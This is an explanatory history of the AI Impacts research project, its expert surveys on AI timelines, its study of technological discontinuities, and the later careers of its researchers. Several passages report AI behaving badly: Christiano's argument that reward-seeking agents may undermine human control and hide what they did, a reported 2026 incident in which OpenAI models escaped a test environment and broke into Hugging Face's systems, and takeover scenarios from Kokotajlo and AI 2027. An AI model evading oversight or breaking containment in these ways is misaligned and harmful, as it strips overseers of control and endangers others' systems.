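# The researchers of AI Impacts since 2014 and their later work

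## How AI Impacts began, and its two founders

AI Impacts is a small research project in Berkeley, California, that tries to work out when advanced artificial intelligence will arrive and what will happen when it does. Katja Grace and Paul Christiano founded it in 2014. It is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that now argues for halting the development of smarter-than-human AI. The project is best known for the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 asked people who publish at leading AI venues for their forecasts. The staff has always been tiny. It had two full-time people in early 2022, and AI Impacts lists only eighteen past contributors, including Christiano.

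AI Impacts aims to answer what it calls "decision relevant questions" about the future of AI. MIRI's *An improved “AI Impacts” website* (2015) reprints the founders' opening argument. They argued that the details of the arrival of human-level AI matter, because people with seven years to prepare should do different things from people with seventy. They also argued that existing data, such as trends in computer hardware or in particular branches of AI, can improve people's guesses about those details.

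Most of the questions are too big to research directly, so the staff break each one into smaller and smaller questions until they reach something a person can look up. Grace (2022), in *Why work at AI Impacts?*, gave the example of how likely AI progress is to jump suddenly at around human level. The answer depends partly on whether sudden jumps are common in technology, and one small piece of evidence on that is whether penicillin caused a sudden change in syphilis trends. Ideally each question gets its own web page, with the conclusion at the top and the support underneath, and the staff revise the pages as evidence and disagreements come in. Grace admitted that many of these trees of questions were still very incomplete.

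In her early work, Grace measured sudden jumps in technology by how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, happened at once. She told Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Katja Grace*, that most technologies she had examined had no such jump, or one of only 10 to 30 years. High-temperature superconductors made close to 100 years of progress at once. The most extreme case was nuclear weapons. The relative effectiveness of explosives had doubled less than twice in the previous 1,100 years, or at best once every 550 years, and then doubled more than eleven times with the first bombs, a jump of about 6,000 years. Grace concluded that big jumps are rare enough that nobody should expect one by default. This is a starting point for thinking about AI rather than a forecast, since AI might differ from other technologies in some way that makes big jumps more likely.

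AI Impacts grew out of an experiment that used structured arguments and repeated rounds of discussion to rank philanthropic causes. Effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with a given amount of money or work) call this problem cause prioritization. Grace had already written *Cause prioritization research* (2014), a short investigation for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours of who was doing such work and who was funding it. According to AI Impacts, the founders turned to AI risk when they saw how little anyone had researched or documented the considerations, although many decisions, including their own, depended on them. They also replaced the structured arguments, which they had found fragile, with a more forgiving "knowledge web". The arguments were probably fragile because one disputed premise can undermine a long chain of reasoning, whereas a disputed page in a web leaves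 most of the other pages unaffected.

In January 2015 Grace was a part-time researcher at MIRI and Christiano was a frequent collaborator there. MIRI received a donation meant for the AI Impacts site and used it to move the founders' pages to a sturdier platform. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) announced $8,700 from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and $49,310 from the Future of Life Institute, which together would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016.

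### How the survey works

Every round of the survey starts from a list of authors. The first list covered everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which Grace wrote with John Salvatier, Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. By 2023 the list covered six venues: NeurIPS (the new name of NIPS), ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the journal JMLR. The team emails each author. For the 2023 round, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 18,459 working addresses and 2,778 people who answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. A pilot had offered payment to one random group of about a thousand authors and nothing to another, and based on the result the team offered everyone $50.

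A low response rate raises the concern that people already worried about AI are more likely to reply. The team tried not to reveal that the first survey covered safety and the long-term future until people had started it. In the 2023 survey, authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average author, but those who did held much the same views on the chance of an extremely bad outcome. This suggests that the lower response from senior researchers did not much affect the results on that question, though respondents may have differed from non-respondents in other ways.

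Software assigns each person a random subset of the questions, and often a random choice between two wordings of the same question. The most important pair of wordings concerns when machines will be able to do everything people do. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines, without human help, can do every task better than people can and at lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions include instructions to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible rather than what anyone will adopt.

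Respondents in 2016, 2022 and 2023 all put FAOL more than sixty years later than HLMI, even though the two sound nearly the same. If machines can do every task, it is hard to see which occupation could be left. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, say they do not know the reason for the gap, but offer some possible explanations. Only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption. The FAOL question comes after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking through particular jobs may lead people to forecast later dates. Some respondents may also have been thinking about adoption despite the instruction not to.

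A second pair of wordings asks for dates in two ways. Half of the respondents name the years by which they would give a milestone a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half give the chance that it will have happened within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023, respondents given the first wording put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those given the second put it 34 years away. In *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (Filan, 2021), Grace guessed that people like to give low probabilities, and that only the second wording lets them.

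Either way, each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fits a smooth curve to them, the cumulative form of the gamma distribution, which gives that person's probability F(t) that the milestone has arrived by any year t. The aggregate forecast is the plain average of these curves:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The two wordings of the date question count equally. The headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%, which doesn't mean that the experts agree on it. If half the respondents were almost certain of HLMI within twenty years and the other half were almost certain that it would take more than a century, the aggregate would stay near 50% for the eighty years in between, even though hardly any respondent would put the probability near 50%.

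Filan asked Grace whether anyone should pay attention to the results when the framing effects were so large. She agreed that the effects should undermine confidence "quite a lot", but thought that averaging noisy answers across enough different wordings could still provide some evidence. Her answer seems about right. The forecasts are weak evidence about dates and much better evidence about what AI researchers think, including how much they disagree. Grace ran the survey partly to make those opinions common knowledge.

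### Katja Grace

AI Impacts gives Grace's background as philosophy, economics and human ecology, and her own site, *Katja Grace*, adds science communication. She told Filan that the project leaned toward history partly because she did not come from machine learning and was less well equipped to run studies that needed deep knowledge of AI systems. She has been the project's lead researcher for most of its existence and still is. *Time* magazine has listed her among the 100 most influential people in AI.

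She explains why she does the work most fully in the March 2022 post, which she wrote as a personal view at the start of a hiring round. She first argues that AI risk is a good area to work in whether or not the risk is real. If AI threatens human survival, the work is obviously important. If it doesn't, many capable people are wasting their effort, and showing this would free them to do something else.

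She then made a more contentious claim, that an extra person with general skills would do more good by "understanding the situation" than by intervening in it, by which she meant technical safety research and most policy work. Her main evidence was that answers to basic questions would change which interventions are worth doing. If advanced AI is five years away, people should be talking to the particular companies and officials who will be in charge, and trying to align systems much like the current ones. If it is twenty years away, there is time for more basic research and for building relationships with institutions. If it is a hundred years away, improving society's general ability to handle new technology becomes more attractive. She guessed, though she said she had not measured this carefully, that ten to a hundred times as much labor was going into intervening as into understanding.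 She contrasted this with climate change, where many scientists have worked for decades on a problem she considered arguably easier to understand.

Grace said she flip-flopped on whether understanding was better or only almost as good. Based on her own evidence, I think the harder problem is connecting the research to decisions. A page about cotton gins has no effect until somebody relates it to a choice about AI, and she had conceded to Filan in July 2021 that outsiders could make little use of such findings unless they were putting serious time into the big questions themselves. She also pointed out that the argument is equally a reason to work at a forecasting site or a university. She thought AI Impacts was distinctive because it published its reasoning openly, in reusable pieces, and looked for questions that a day and a rough calculation could clarify, though she added that the staff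 usually failed to keep things short.

### Paul Christiano

Christiano has a mathematics degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a doctorate in computer science from Berkeley. The record does not show how long he worked on AI Impacts. The last clear sign that he was actively involved is from January 2015, when he and Grace named themselves in *The AI Impacts Blog* as the project's current authors. The July 2015 grants covered one part-time researcher, and by autumn 2016 Kumar was describing AI Impacts as Grace's project.

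From 2017 to 2021 Christiano was at OpenAI, where he ran the language model alignment team and did early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training pushes the first model toward outputs the second rates highly. He then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on aligning AI systems with human interests. ARC also started a group to test companies' most advanced models from outside, and the group became a separate organization, METR. Christiano advised METR and sat on its board, but METR's *Paul Christiano* records that he no longer has any affiliation with it.

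In April 2024 Christiano joined the US government. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024) describes him as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, where he would design and run tests of frontier models, especially for capabilities relevant to national security. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Christiano was technical lead under both names and later moved to an advisory role.

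Accounts of Paul Christiano's present posts conflict, mostly because some are out of date. The older version of *Paul Christiano*, a biography from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, describes him as a CAISI adviser who "previously ran" the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The newer version lists him as ARC's executive director and still a CAISI adviser, as does his own site. ARC lists him as executive director, president and board member. So he left the leadership of ARC and had returned by November 2026. He is still a CAISI adviser, and has also sat on the board of the OpenAI Foundation since September 2026.

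The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, OpenAI Group PBC. Christiano is a full member of the nonprofit's board and a non-voting observer on the company's. In its announcement, the Foundation said that at CAISI he would recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This excludes him from much of the work he went into government to do.

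He also joined the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI and can halt the release of a model it considers unsafe. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press (carried in Fortune, 2025) that the committee deals with the whole range of safety problems that widely used AI systems raise, not just existential risks. In the court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models.

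How much the committee can see is less clear. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, found no public evidence that the nonprofit had dedicated staff to oversee the company, and the committee's members are part-time. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI firm. The campaigners could not establish whether OpenAI had told the committee about earlier containment failures before then.

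Christiano explained his decision in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* on 9 September 2026. He wrote that he now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He was joining because he thought OpenAI could greatly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion, and he asked outsiders to judge the company by behavior they could verify.

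Christiano's argument has two parts, one about speed and one about motive. Once AI systems can do all of AI research, each improvement yields more and better researchers, who make further improvements. If that loop is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He thought full automation could be anywhere from several months to several years away. As for motive, developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, and an agent that wants reward may have reason to undermine human control and hide what it has done. He thought recent incidents had shown that this was more than a theoretical possibility. The speed argument is the less certain one, and he called the evidence on whether the loop would be strong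 enough "very uncertain".

In a footnote he put the overall risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and said that the numbers expressed a subjective belief and did not come from a model. Two months later he sounded more alarmed. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he opened a lecture series in Toronto by declaring a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Speaking as a private citizen in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down, and said the risk of takeover in that year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". That may be higher than September's 4%, but the phrase is too loose to tell, because 4% is itself proportionally closer to 10% than to 1%.

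## The small team of 2015 to 2021: Salvatier, McCaslin, Bergal and Kokotajlo

In the summer of 2015, AI Impacts had money for one part-time researcher. By November, two software engineers, John Salvatier from Amazon and Stephanie Zolayvar from Google, had moved from Seattle to Berkeley to try out the work. Grace (2015) reported in *Recently at AI Impacts* that Salvatier was helping to design a survey of AI researchers and Zolayvar was looking into claims of sudden technological progress. Those two lines of work became the project's main output for the next five years.

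### John Salvatier and the 2016 survey

Salvatier was the primary author of PyMC3, a software package for Bayesian statistics, according to PyData's *John Salvatier*. At AI Impacts he and Grace interviewed AI researchers at length. Grace wanted elaborate answers from at least one person, instead of one-word answers from everybody to questions they might have misunderstood. The team then used such interviews to write the survey questions, and Salvatier became second author of the resulting paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

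The survey ran from 3 May to 28 June 2016. The team contacted 1,634 researchers, and 352 (21%) responded. Their aggregate forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by about 2061. For full automation of labor, it was a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122 years.

The paper's supplement makes the forecasts look even less coherent. The survey asked when machines would be able to do particular jobs, including AI research. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia put HLMI 30 years away but the automation of AI researchers 109 years away. Those who had been undergraduates in North America gave 74 and 124 years. Like full automation of labor, the automation of AI researchers should not come later than HLMI.

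The 44-year gap between Asia and North America was also by far the largest difference between groups. Seniority and citation counts did not predict forecasts. If the forecasts came mainly from expertise, one would expect experience to matter more than where a person went to college.

Respondents also forecast 32 narrower milestones and expected 20 of them within ten years. They gave AI a 50% chance of writing high-school essays by 2026, driving a truck by 2027, writing a bestselling book by 2049 and performing surgery by 2053. Chatbots were writing good high-school essays by 2023, a few years earlier than forecast.

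Most respondents did not expect an abrupt takeoff. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at everything within two years of HLMI, and a 20% chance of explosive technological progress in the same period. The median probability that HLMI's long-run effects would be "extremely good" was 20%, and the median for extremely bad effects, such as human extinction, was 5%. Even so, 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, and only 12% wanted less.

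Salvatier's work after the 2017 paper, and his present post, are unconfirmed.

### Sudden jumps in technology

The respondents' 10% was an opinion about AI. AI Impacts also wanted a base rate, meaning how often technologies in general jump far ahead of their trend. It collected about ninety suggested examples, partly by offering a bounty and asking on Facebook and Quora. The work ran from at least 2015 through 2019 (AI Impacts, 2019).

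The staff measured each jump in years of earlier progress, as Grace had with her first cases, and subtracted the years that had really gone by:

jump = (new value − last value) / earlier rate − years since the last value

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) illustrates this with a record that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. A new invention reaches 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the old rate, but only five years have passed, so the invention arrived 95 years early. The staff called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a jump of more than 100 years large. They called a jump robust if, in their judgment, the new point lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the old trend.

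The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, shows how much the size of a jump in progress depends on the metric. Until then, the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was a ship that took over a week. For a 140-character message, the cable was a jump equal to 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words. Grace (2020) calculated in *Discontinuous progress in history* that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship, so the cable may have brought no progress for long messages.

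Altogether the staff examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology and found 63 events that caused a jump of at least ten years. Most of these were departures from noisy or patchy trends. Only ten were both large and robust:

| Event | Trend | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
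| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 |
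| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 |

The *Great Eastern* belongs on the list only if one expects ships to grow linearly or exponentially. British warships had been growing along a hyperbola, a curve that approaches infinity at a fixed date, here the late 1860s. The ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

Grace's most useful explanation is that steady progress can cause a sudden jump in a record when a technology has to pass a threshold before it counts. Airplanes got faster every year after 1903, but they couldn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles. When one did, in 1919, the record reflected sixteen years of gradual improvement all at once. Missiles caused a similar jump in 1957, which someone could have predicted from rocket speeds and ranges, though not from the record itself. The same could happen with AI if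 systems improve steadily but are useless for some job until they reach a minimum level of reliability.

Of the 38 trends, 32% had at least one large, robust jump. The staff had chosen trends that seemed likely to have jumps, so this is at best an upper limit for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, an outside estimate, started from 50 technologies, counted 12 with big jumps, and guessed that a third of those would survive closer study. That gives 4 in 50, or 8%, and the paper said even this might be too high. Grace, by contrast, ended up thinking that large jumps were more common than she had believed, though still not that common.

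Neither of the two AI trends contained a jump of ten years. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that helped set off the deep learning boom, was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition, and chess programs improved very smoothly. Two cases are too few to draw firm conclusions about AI. It may matter more that the rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. Grace called this a quick observation that needed checking, but if it holds, a jump is a warning that more fast progress is coming.

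Rick Korzekwa, who worked on the investigation and later directed AI Impacts, noticed some regularities that the statistics leave out. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, described four:

- The first version of a technology is almost always terrible. The 1858 cable failed after three weeks, and the first apparatus for purifying penicillin did not make enough to save the first patient.
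- Progress then speeds up. The brightest artificial light had doubled in intensity about every ten years from 1800 to 1945. After the invention of the laser in 1960 it doubled every six months for more than fifteen years.
- Lesser-known advances usually come first. Doctors already had a drug nicknamed the "magic bullet" before they had penicillin.
- Experts disagree about what will work until something does. Few of the people racing to build a laser expected the winning design to succeed.

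If AI fits these patterns, a dangerous new capability will first appear in a system that performs badly, and people will have little time before a much better one follows. The atomic bomb is the main exception. The Manhattan Project needed a usable weapon quickly and had very little material, so its engineers solved the practical problems before they tested anything. Korzekwa thought a multi-billion-dollar state effort could do the same with AI.

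He thought there was a roughly 50% chance that at least one of the four patterns was mostly wrong. His examples also came from the pool of suspected jumps, so they are a poor sample of technology as a whole.

### Asya Bergal, from interviews to grants

Asya Bergal has a computer science degree from MIT and worked as a trader and software engineer at a cryptocurrency hedge fund before joining AI Impacts. Grace names her, Korzekwa and Daniel Kokotajlo as the main contributors to the work on jumps. In 2019 she and Robert Long, another researcher there, led interviews with people who were relatively optimistic that advanced AI would be safe. They talked to Paul Christiano, the AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Adam Gleave, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the economist Robin Hanson.

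The optimism depended heavily on AI improving without sudden jumps. Bergal (2020), in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, reported that all five seemed to expect this. Shah pictured a system twice as capable as a human, then one three times as capable, then four, and stressed that these steps need not be slow in calendar time. With such gradual progress, AI systems would fail in survivable ways before they could fail in fatal ones, and developers would learn from the failures. Shah said he would be pretty worried if somebody went straight from a system twice as capable as a human to one 10,000 times as capable.

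Rohin Shah also summarized four of the conversations, including his own, in a newsletter. He wrote that the interviewees found the traditional arguments for AI risk unconvincing. They also thought the problem would be easier to solve later, with more evidence about powerful systems, and expected ordinary machine learning researchers to try to solve it once that evidence came in.

Bergal thought the disagreement depended mainly on what developers would do after a failure. People at MIRI tended to think developers would patch the symptom and redeploy the system, while the optimists thought they would fix the cause. She noted that this is hardly a technical question, and that economists or sociologists might answer it better than the safety researchers she was inclined to defer to. Gleave, though an optimist, partly shared MIRI's worry. He thought the field had become almost obsessed with flashy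 results and paid too little attention to reliability.

The interviews are good evidence of why these people disagreed with MIRI. They are weak evidence that the disagreement was right, because Bergal chose people who were optimistic, and several admitted that they did not understand MIRI's reasons well. Christiano has since become far more worried, as his statement on joining the OpenAI board shows.

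In June 2020 Bergal joined the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a part of Effective Altruism Funds (EA Funds) that makes grants for work on risks to humanity's long-term future. She became its chair in February 2021. Fund managers decide which applications to fund, and most spend 3 to 10 hours a week on this alongside other jobs. The chair assigns the applications and tracks deadlines. Most applications had been read by only one manager, and Bergal also gave a second opinion on these.

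Her biggest change was to accept applications at any time instead of in three rounds a year. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal (2023) thought this had brought in good projects that no other funder would have seen. It also created far more work. In 2020 the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million. In the year to March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million. The average reply took 54 days, and she accepted a fair share of the blame for the delays. Rebecca Kagan, a former fund manager, commented under the post that overstretched managers had relied on their personal networks, which made applicants they already knew much more likely to get money.

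By then Bergal also worked at Open Philanthropy, a much larger grantmaker (now called Coefficient Giving) that supported EA Funds. She had joined it in April 2021. In 2023 Open Philanthropy and EA Funds decided that they were too close. *EA Funds organisational update* announced that Bergal planned to step down as LTFF chair that October, and that Open Philanthropy would phase out its support for the fund by matching other people's donations for six months.

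Coefficient Giving's *Asya Bergal* lists her as an associate program officer for capacity building in global catastrophic risks, a post she still held in August 2026. Grantable's *Building Capacity to Address Risks from Transformative AI Grant* describes the program's AI grants as funding projects that draw talented people into work on AI risk and strengthen their professional networks. Her team is one of several in a division that Coefficient Giving expected to give away around $1 billion in 2026.

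The LTFF no longer exists. Its managers stepped back in August 2026, partly because other funders had entered the area and partly because they preferred other work. Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that the fund's record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people, so a new team should not inherit the name. About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants and similar projects, and another $0.9 million would start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

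### Tegan McCaslin

Tegan McCaslin studied brains for AI Impacts. Her post *Primates vs birds* (2019) asked whether one kind of brain architecture produces more intelligence than another from a similar number of neurons. The question is relevant to AI because people disagree about how far intelligence depends on the amount of computation and how far on its arrangement.

McCaslin later worked on forecasting. Hickman, in *Molly G Hickman*, lists her as a coauthor of *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), a Forecasting Research Institute report on a long-running tournament about threats to humanity. The LTFF had helped pay for the tournament, and Bergal counted that grant among the fund's best. McCaslin's current job is unconfirmed.

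### Daniel Kokotajlo and "AI 2027"

Daniel Kokotajlo came to AI Impacts from philosophy. In 2019 he wrote up what the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting experiment, had found about the habits of accurate forecasters. His best-known piece from that period, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), argued that small groups of Europeans had conquered much larger societies with only modest advantages in technology, so an AI might not need an overwhelming lead to take control.

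Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he estimated that the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After journalists published the terms in May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized. The company said it would not take back anyone's vested equity, and it released most former employees from the promise.

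Kokotajlo then founded the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In April 2025 he published *AI 2027* with the forecaster Eli Lifland, the blogger Scott Alexander and two others. It is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes a superhuman programmer in early 2027 and superintelligent by the end of that year. The story has two endings, and in one of them AI kills nearly everyone.

The date for the superhuman programmer came largely from extending a trend. METR, the testing group that began inside Christiano's Alignment Research Center, gives AI systems software tasks and records how long the same tasks take skilled people. A system's "time horizon" is the length of the tasks it completes at some fixed rate, such as half the time. The *AI 2027* forecasters estimated how long a horizon a superhuman programmer would need and when the trend would reach it. They then derived the later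 dates by estimating how much such programmers would speed up AI research.

A crucial assumption was that the doublings might get faster. Suppose the first doubling of the time horizon takes d months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before. The total for all of them, without end, is

d + 0.9d + 0.81d + … = d / (1 − 0.9) = 10d

If the first doubling takes five months, the horizon becomes infinite after fifty months. In June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal criticized this part of the model in detail, arguing that the curve reaches infinity on roughly the same date almost regardless of how capable today's systems are, and that the forecasters had given little evidence for choosing it. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, but he defended the shape of the curve. He argued that a system that can do any task a person can do, however long, has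 an infinite time horizon, so the trend must bend upward at some point if AI ever gets that far. This is a good argument that the trend will bend eventually, but a much weaker one that it will do so by 2027.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton disagree with *AI 2027* more broadly. They see AI as a normal technology whose economic and social effects will take decades, a view that Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts with the scenario. Better forecasts of coding ability would not settle the dispute, because much of it is about how quickly the rest of the world can change.

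The group published a new model on December 31, 2025. In it, AI automates coding first and then "research taste", the skill of choosing what to investigate. The model still uses time horizons to set the date for the first stage, but now does so by estimating the effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better algorithms) that a system would need. The milestone for that stage is now the "Automated Coder", reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

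The press treated this as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo and his coauthors now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Kokotajlo agreed that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario, but added that the authors' forecasts were already later than 2027 when they published it. The newspaper's date for autonomous coding is also closer to Lifland's forecast than to Kokotajlo's. According to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026), Lifland's median was early 2032 and Kokotajlo's was late 2029.

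Three months later both men moved their dates earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder at mid-2028, partly because METR had issued a new version of its time horizon measurements. The group's next forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), shortened the timelines only slightly, but the group was somewhat more confident because it had improved the model and had better evidence.

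### Other early contributors

AI Impacts also lists Ben Hoffman, Connor Flexman, Michael Wulfsohn, Ronja Lutz, Justis Mills, Finan Adamson, Ronny Fernandez and Zolayvar as past contributors, without describing what they did. In 2015, Zolayvar was also asked to make sense of the interviews with AI researchers and write a glossary of AI risk terms. Adamson suggested possible cases for the study of technological jumps, and Fernandez took part in the interview with Christiano. The later jobs of all eight are unconfirmed.

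## The expansion of 2022 and 2023: Korzekwa, Stein-Perlman, Heninger and Stewart

AI Impacts began 2022 with two full-time staff and ended it with seven. In a December update, Stewart and Grace (2022) reported that the project had chosen the five new staff from more than 250 applicants. Elizabeth Santos became operations lead and Harlan Stewart a research assistant. Zach Stein-Perlman, Aysja Johnson and Jeffrey Heninger became research analysts, though Heninger's hiring was not quite complete. Six interns also worked on research projects over the summer.

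Katja Grace and Rick Korzekwa traded some responsibilities during the year. Korzekwa became director and took charge of most decisions about running the organization, while Grace became lead researcher and kept a veto.

The new team had little money. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds a lot of AI safety work, had just given $546,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy had given $364,893 to cover three months. The project had also expected the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, to pay for the 2022 survey, but the exchange collapsed before the money came. Paying the respondents had cost about $30,000, and Stewart and Grace offered the funders' share of "moral credit" to anyone who would cover that cost.

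In December the project had about $662,000, enough for five to eight months, which implies spending of roughly $1 million to $1.6 million a year. Stewart and Grace asked for another $395,000 to $895,000 to get through 2023. Hiring five people with less than a year's money in hand meant relying on further donations. By October 2023, AI Impacts listed only four full-time staff: Korzekwa, Stein-Perlman, Stewart and Heninger. Johnson was no longer listed, and neither was Santos, who had also compiled a database of prizes for achieving specific technical goals.

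### The 2022 and 2023 surveys

The best-known work of these two years was a pair of new surveys. Grace and Stein-Perlman ran the first with Ben Weinstein-Raun, an independent collaborator, between June and August 2022. It received responses from 738 researchers. The second took place in October 2023 and had 2,778 respondents. Stewart, Korzekwa and Stephen Thomas of AI Impacts worked on it with Grace, Weinstein-Raun, Julia Fabienne Sandkühler of the University of Bonn and Jan Brauner of Oxford. The final paper, published in October 2025, covers both surveys and also lists Stein-Perlman and John Salvatier as authors.

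| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

Some of these dates differ by a year or two from the ones AI Impacts first published. For example, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) gave the 2022 forecast for HLMI as 2059, and the team later moved it to 2060 after making small changes to its code and data cleaning.

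The HLMI date moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by thirteen years in just over a year. The obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two surveys. A change in respondents is a less likely explanation. The 2023 survey covered six venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the new venues had similar opinions to the others.

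The shift also appeared under both wordings of the date question. In 2022, people who supplied years put a 50% chance of HLMI 29 years away, and people who supplied probabilities put it 46 years away. By 2023 both figures had fallen by twelve years, so AI researchers really had changed their minds. But another eventful year could move the forecast just as far, so the specific date of 2047 deserves little weight.

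Forecasts for narrower tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, respondents predicted earlier dates for 21 and later dates for 11, and the average change was only one year. A few forecasts changed a lot. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel by about 2030, and they predicted the full automation of AI researchers 25 years earlier than in the previous round.

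Grace and colleagues also estimated the date of human-level AI less directly. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it, then extrapolated from that rate. An area that had covered a third of the distance in ten years, for example, would need another twenty. The median result was 19 years, which is close to the 24 years respondents gave for HLMI and far from the 93 they gave for full automation of labor. This is a reason to take the HLMI date more seriously than the date for full automation.

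However, the method is crude. It ignores acceleration, which would make the real wait shorter, and 60% of respondents thought progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there. It also treats each area separately. AI could reach human level in many existing areas of research well before it can do every task, which would make the wait longer.

The median respondent in 2022 gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, such as human extinction, the same as in 2016. Of all respondents, 48% gave at least a 10% chance and a quarter gave zero.

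Grace thought in retrospect that "extremely bad" was ambiguous, so the 2022 survey added two questions about human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5% for the question about AI in general and 10% for the question only about people failing to control AI. These estimates are inconsistent, because failing to control AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. However, different people answered the two questions, and Grace suggested that the medians might differ only because both were close to the divide between people who answered 5% and people who answered 10%.

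AI Impacts reported that the 2023 medians were again 5% or more on all four questions about extinction or similar outcomes. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the question. About 68% thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad one. Seventy percent of respondents wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks.

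### Rick Korzekwa

Korzekwa has a PhD from the University of Texas at Austin, where he worked on experimental plasma physics and nonlinear optics. He worked on AI Impacts' study of technological jumps and was probably one of its two full-time staff at the start of 2022. As director, he shared senior authorship of the paper on the surveys.

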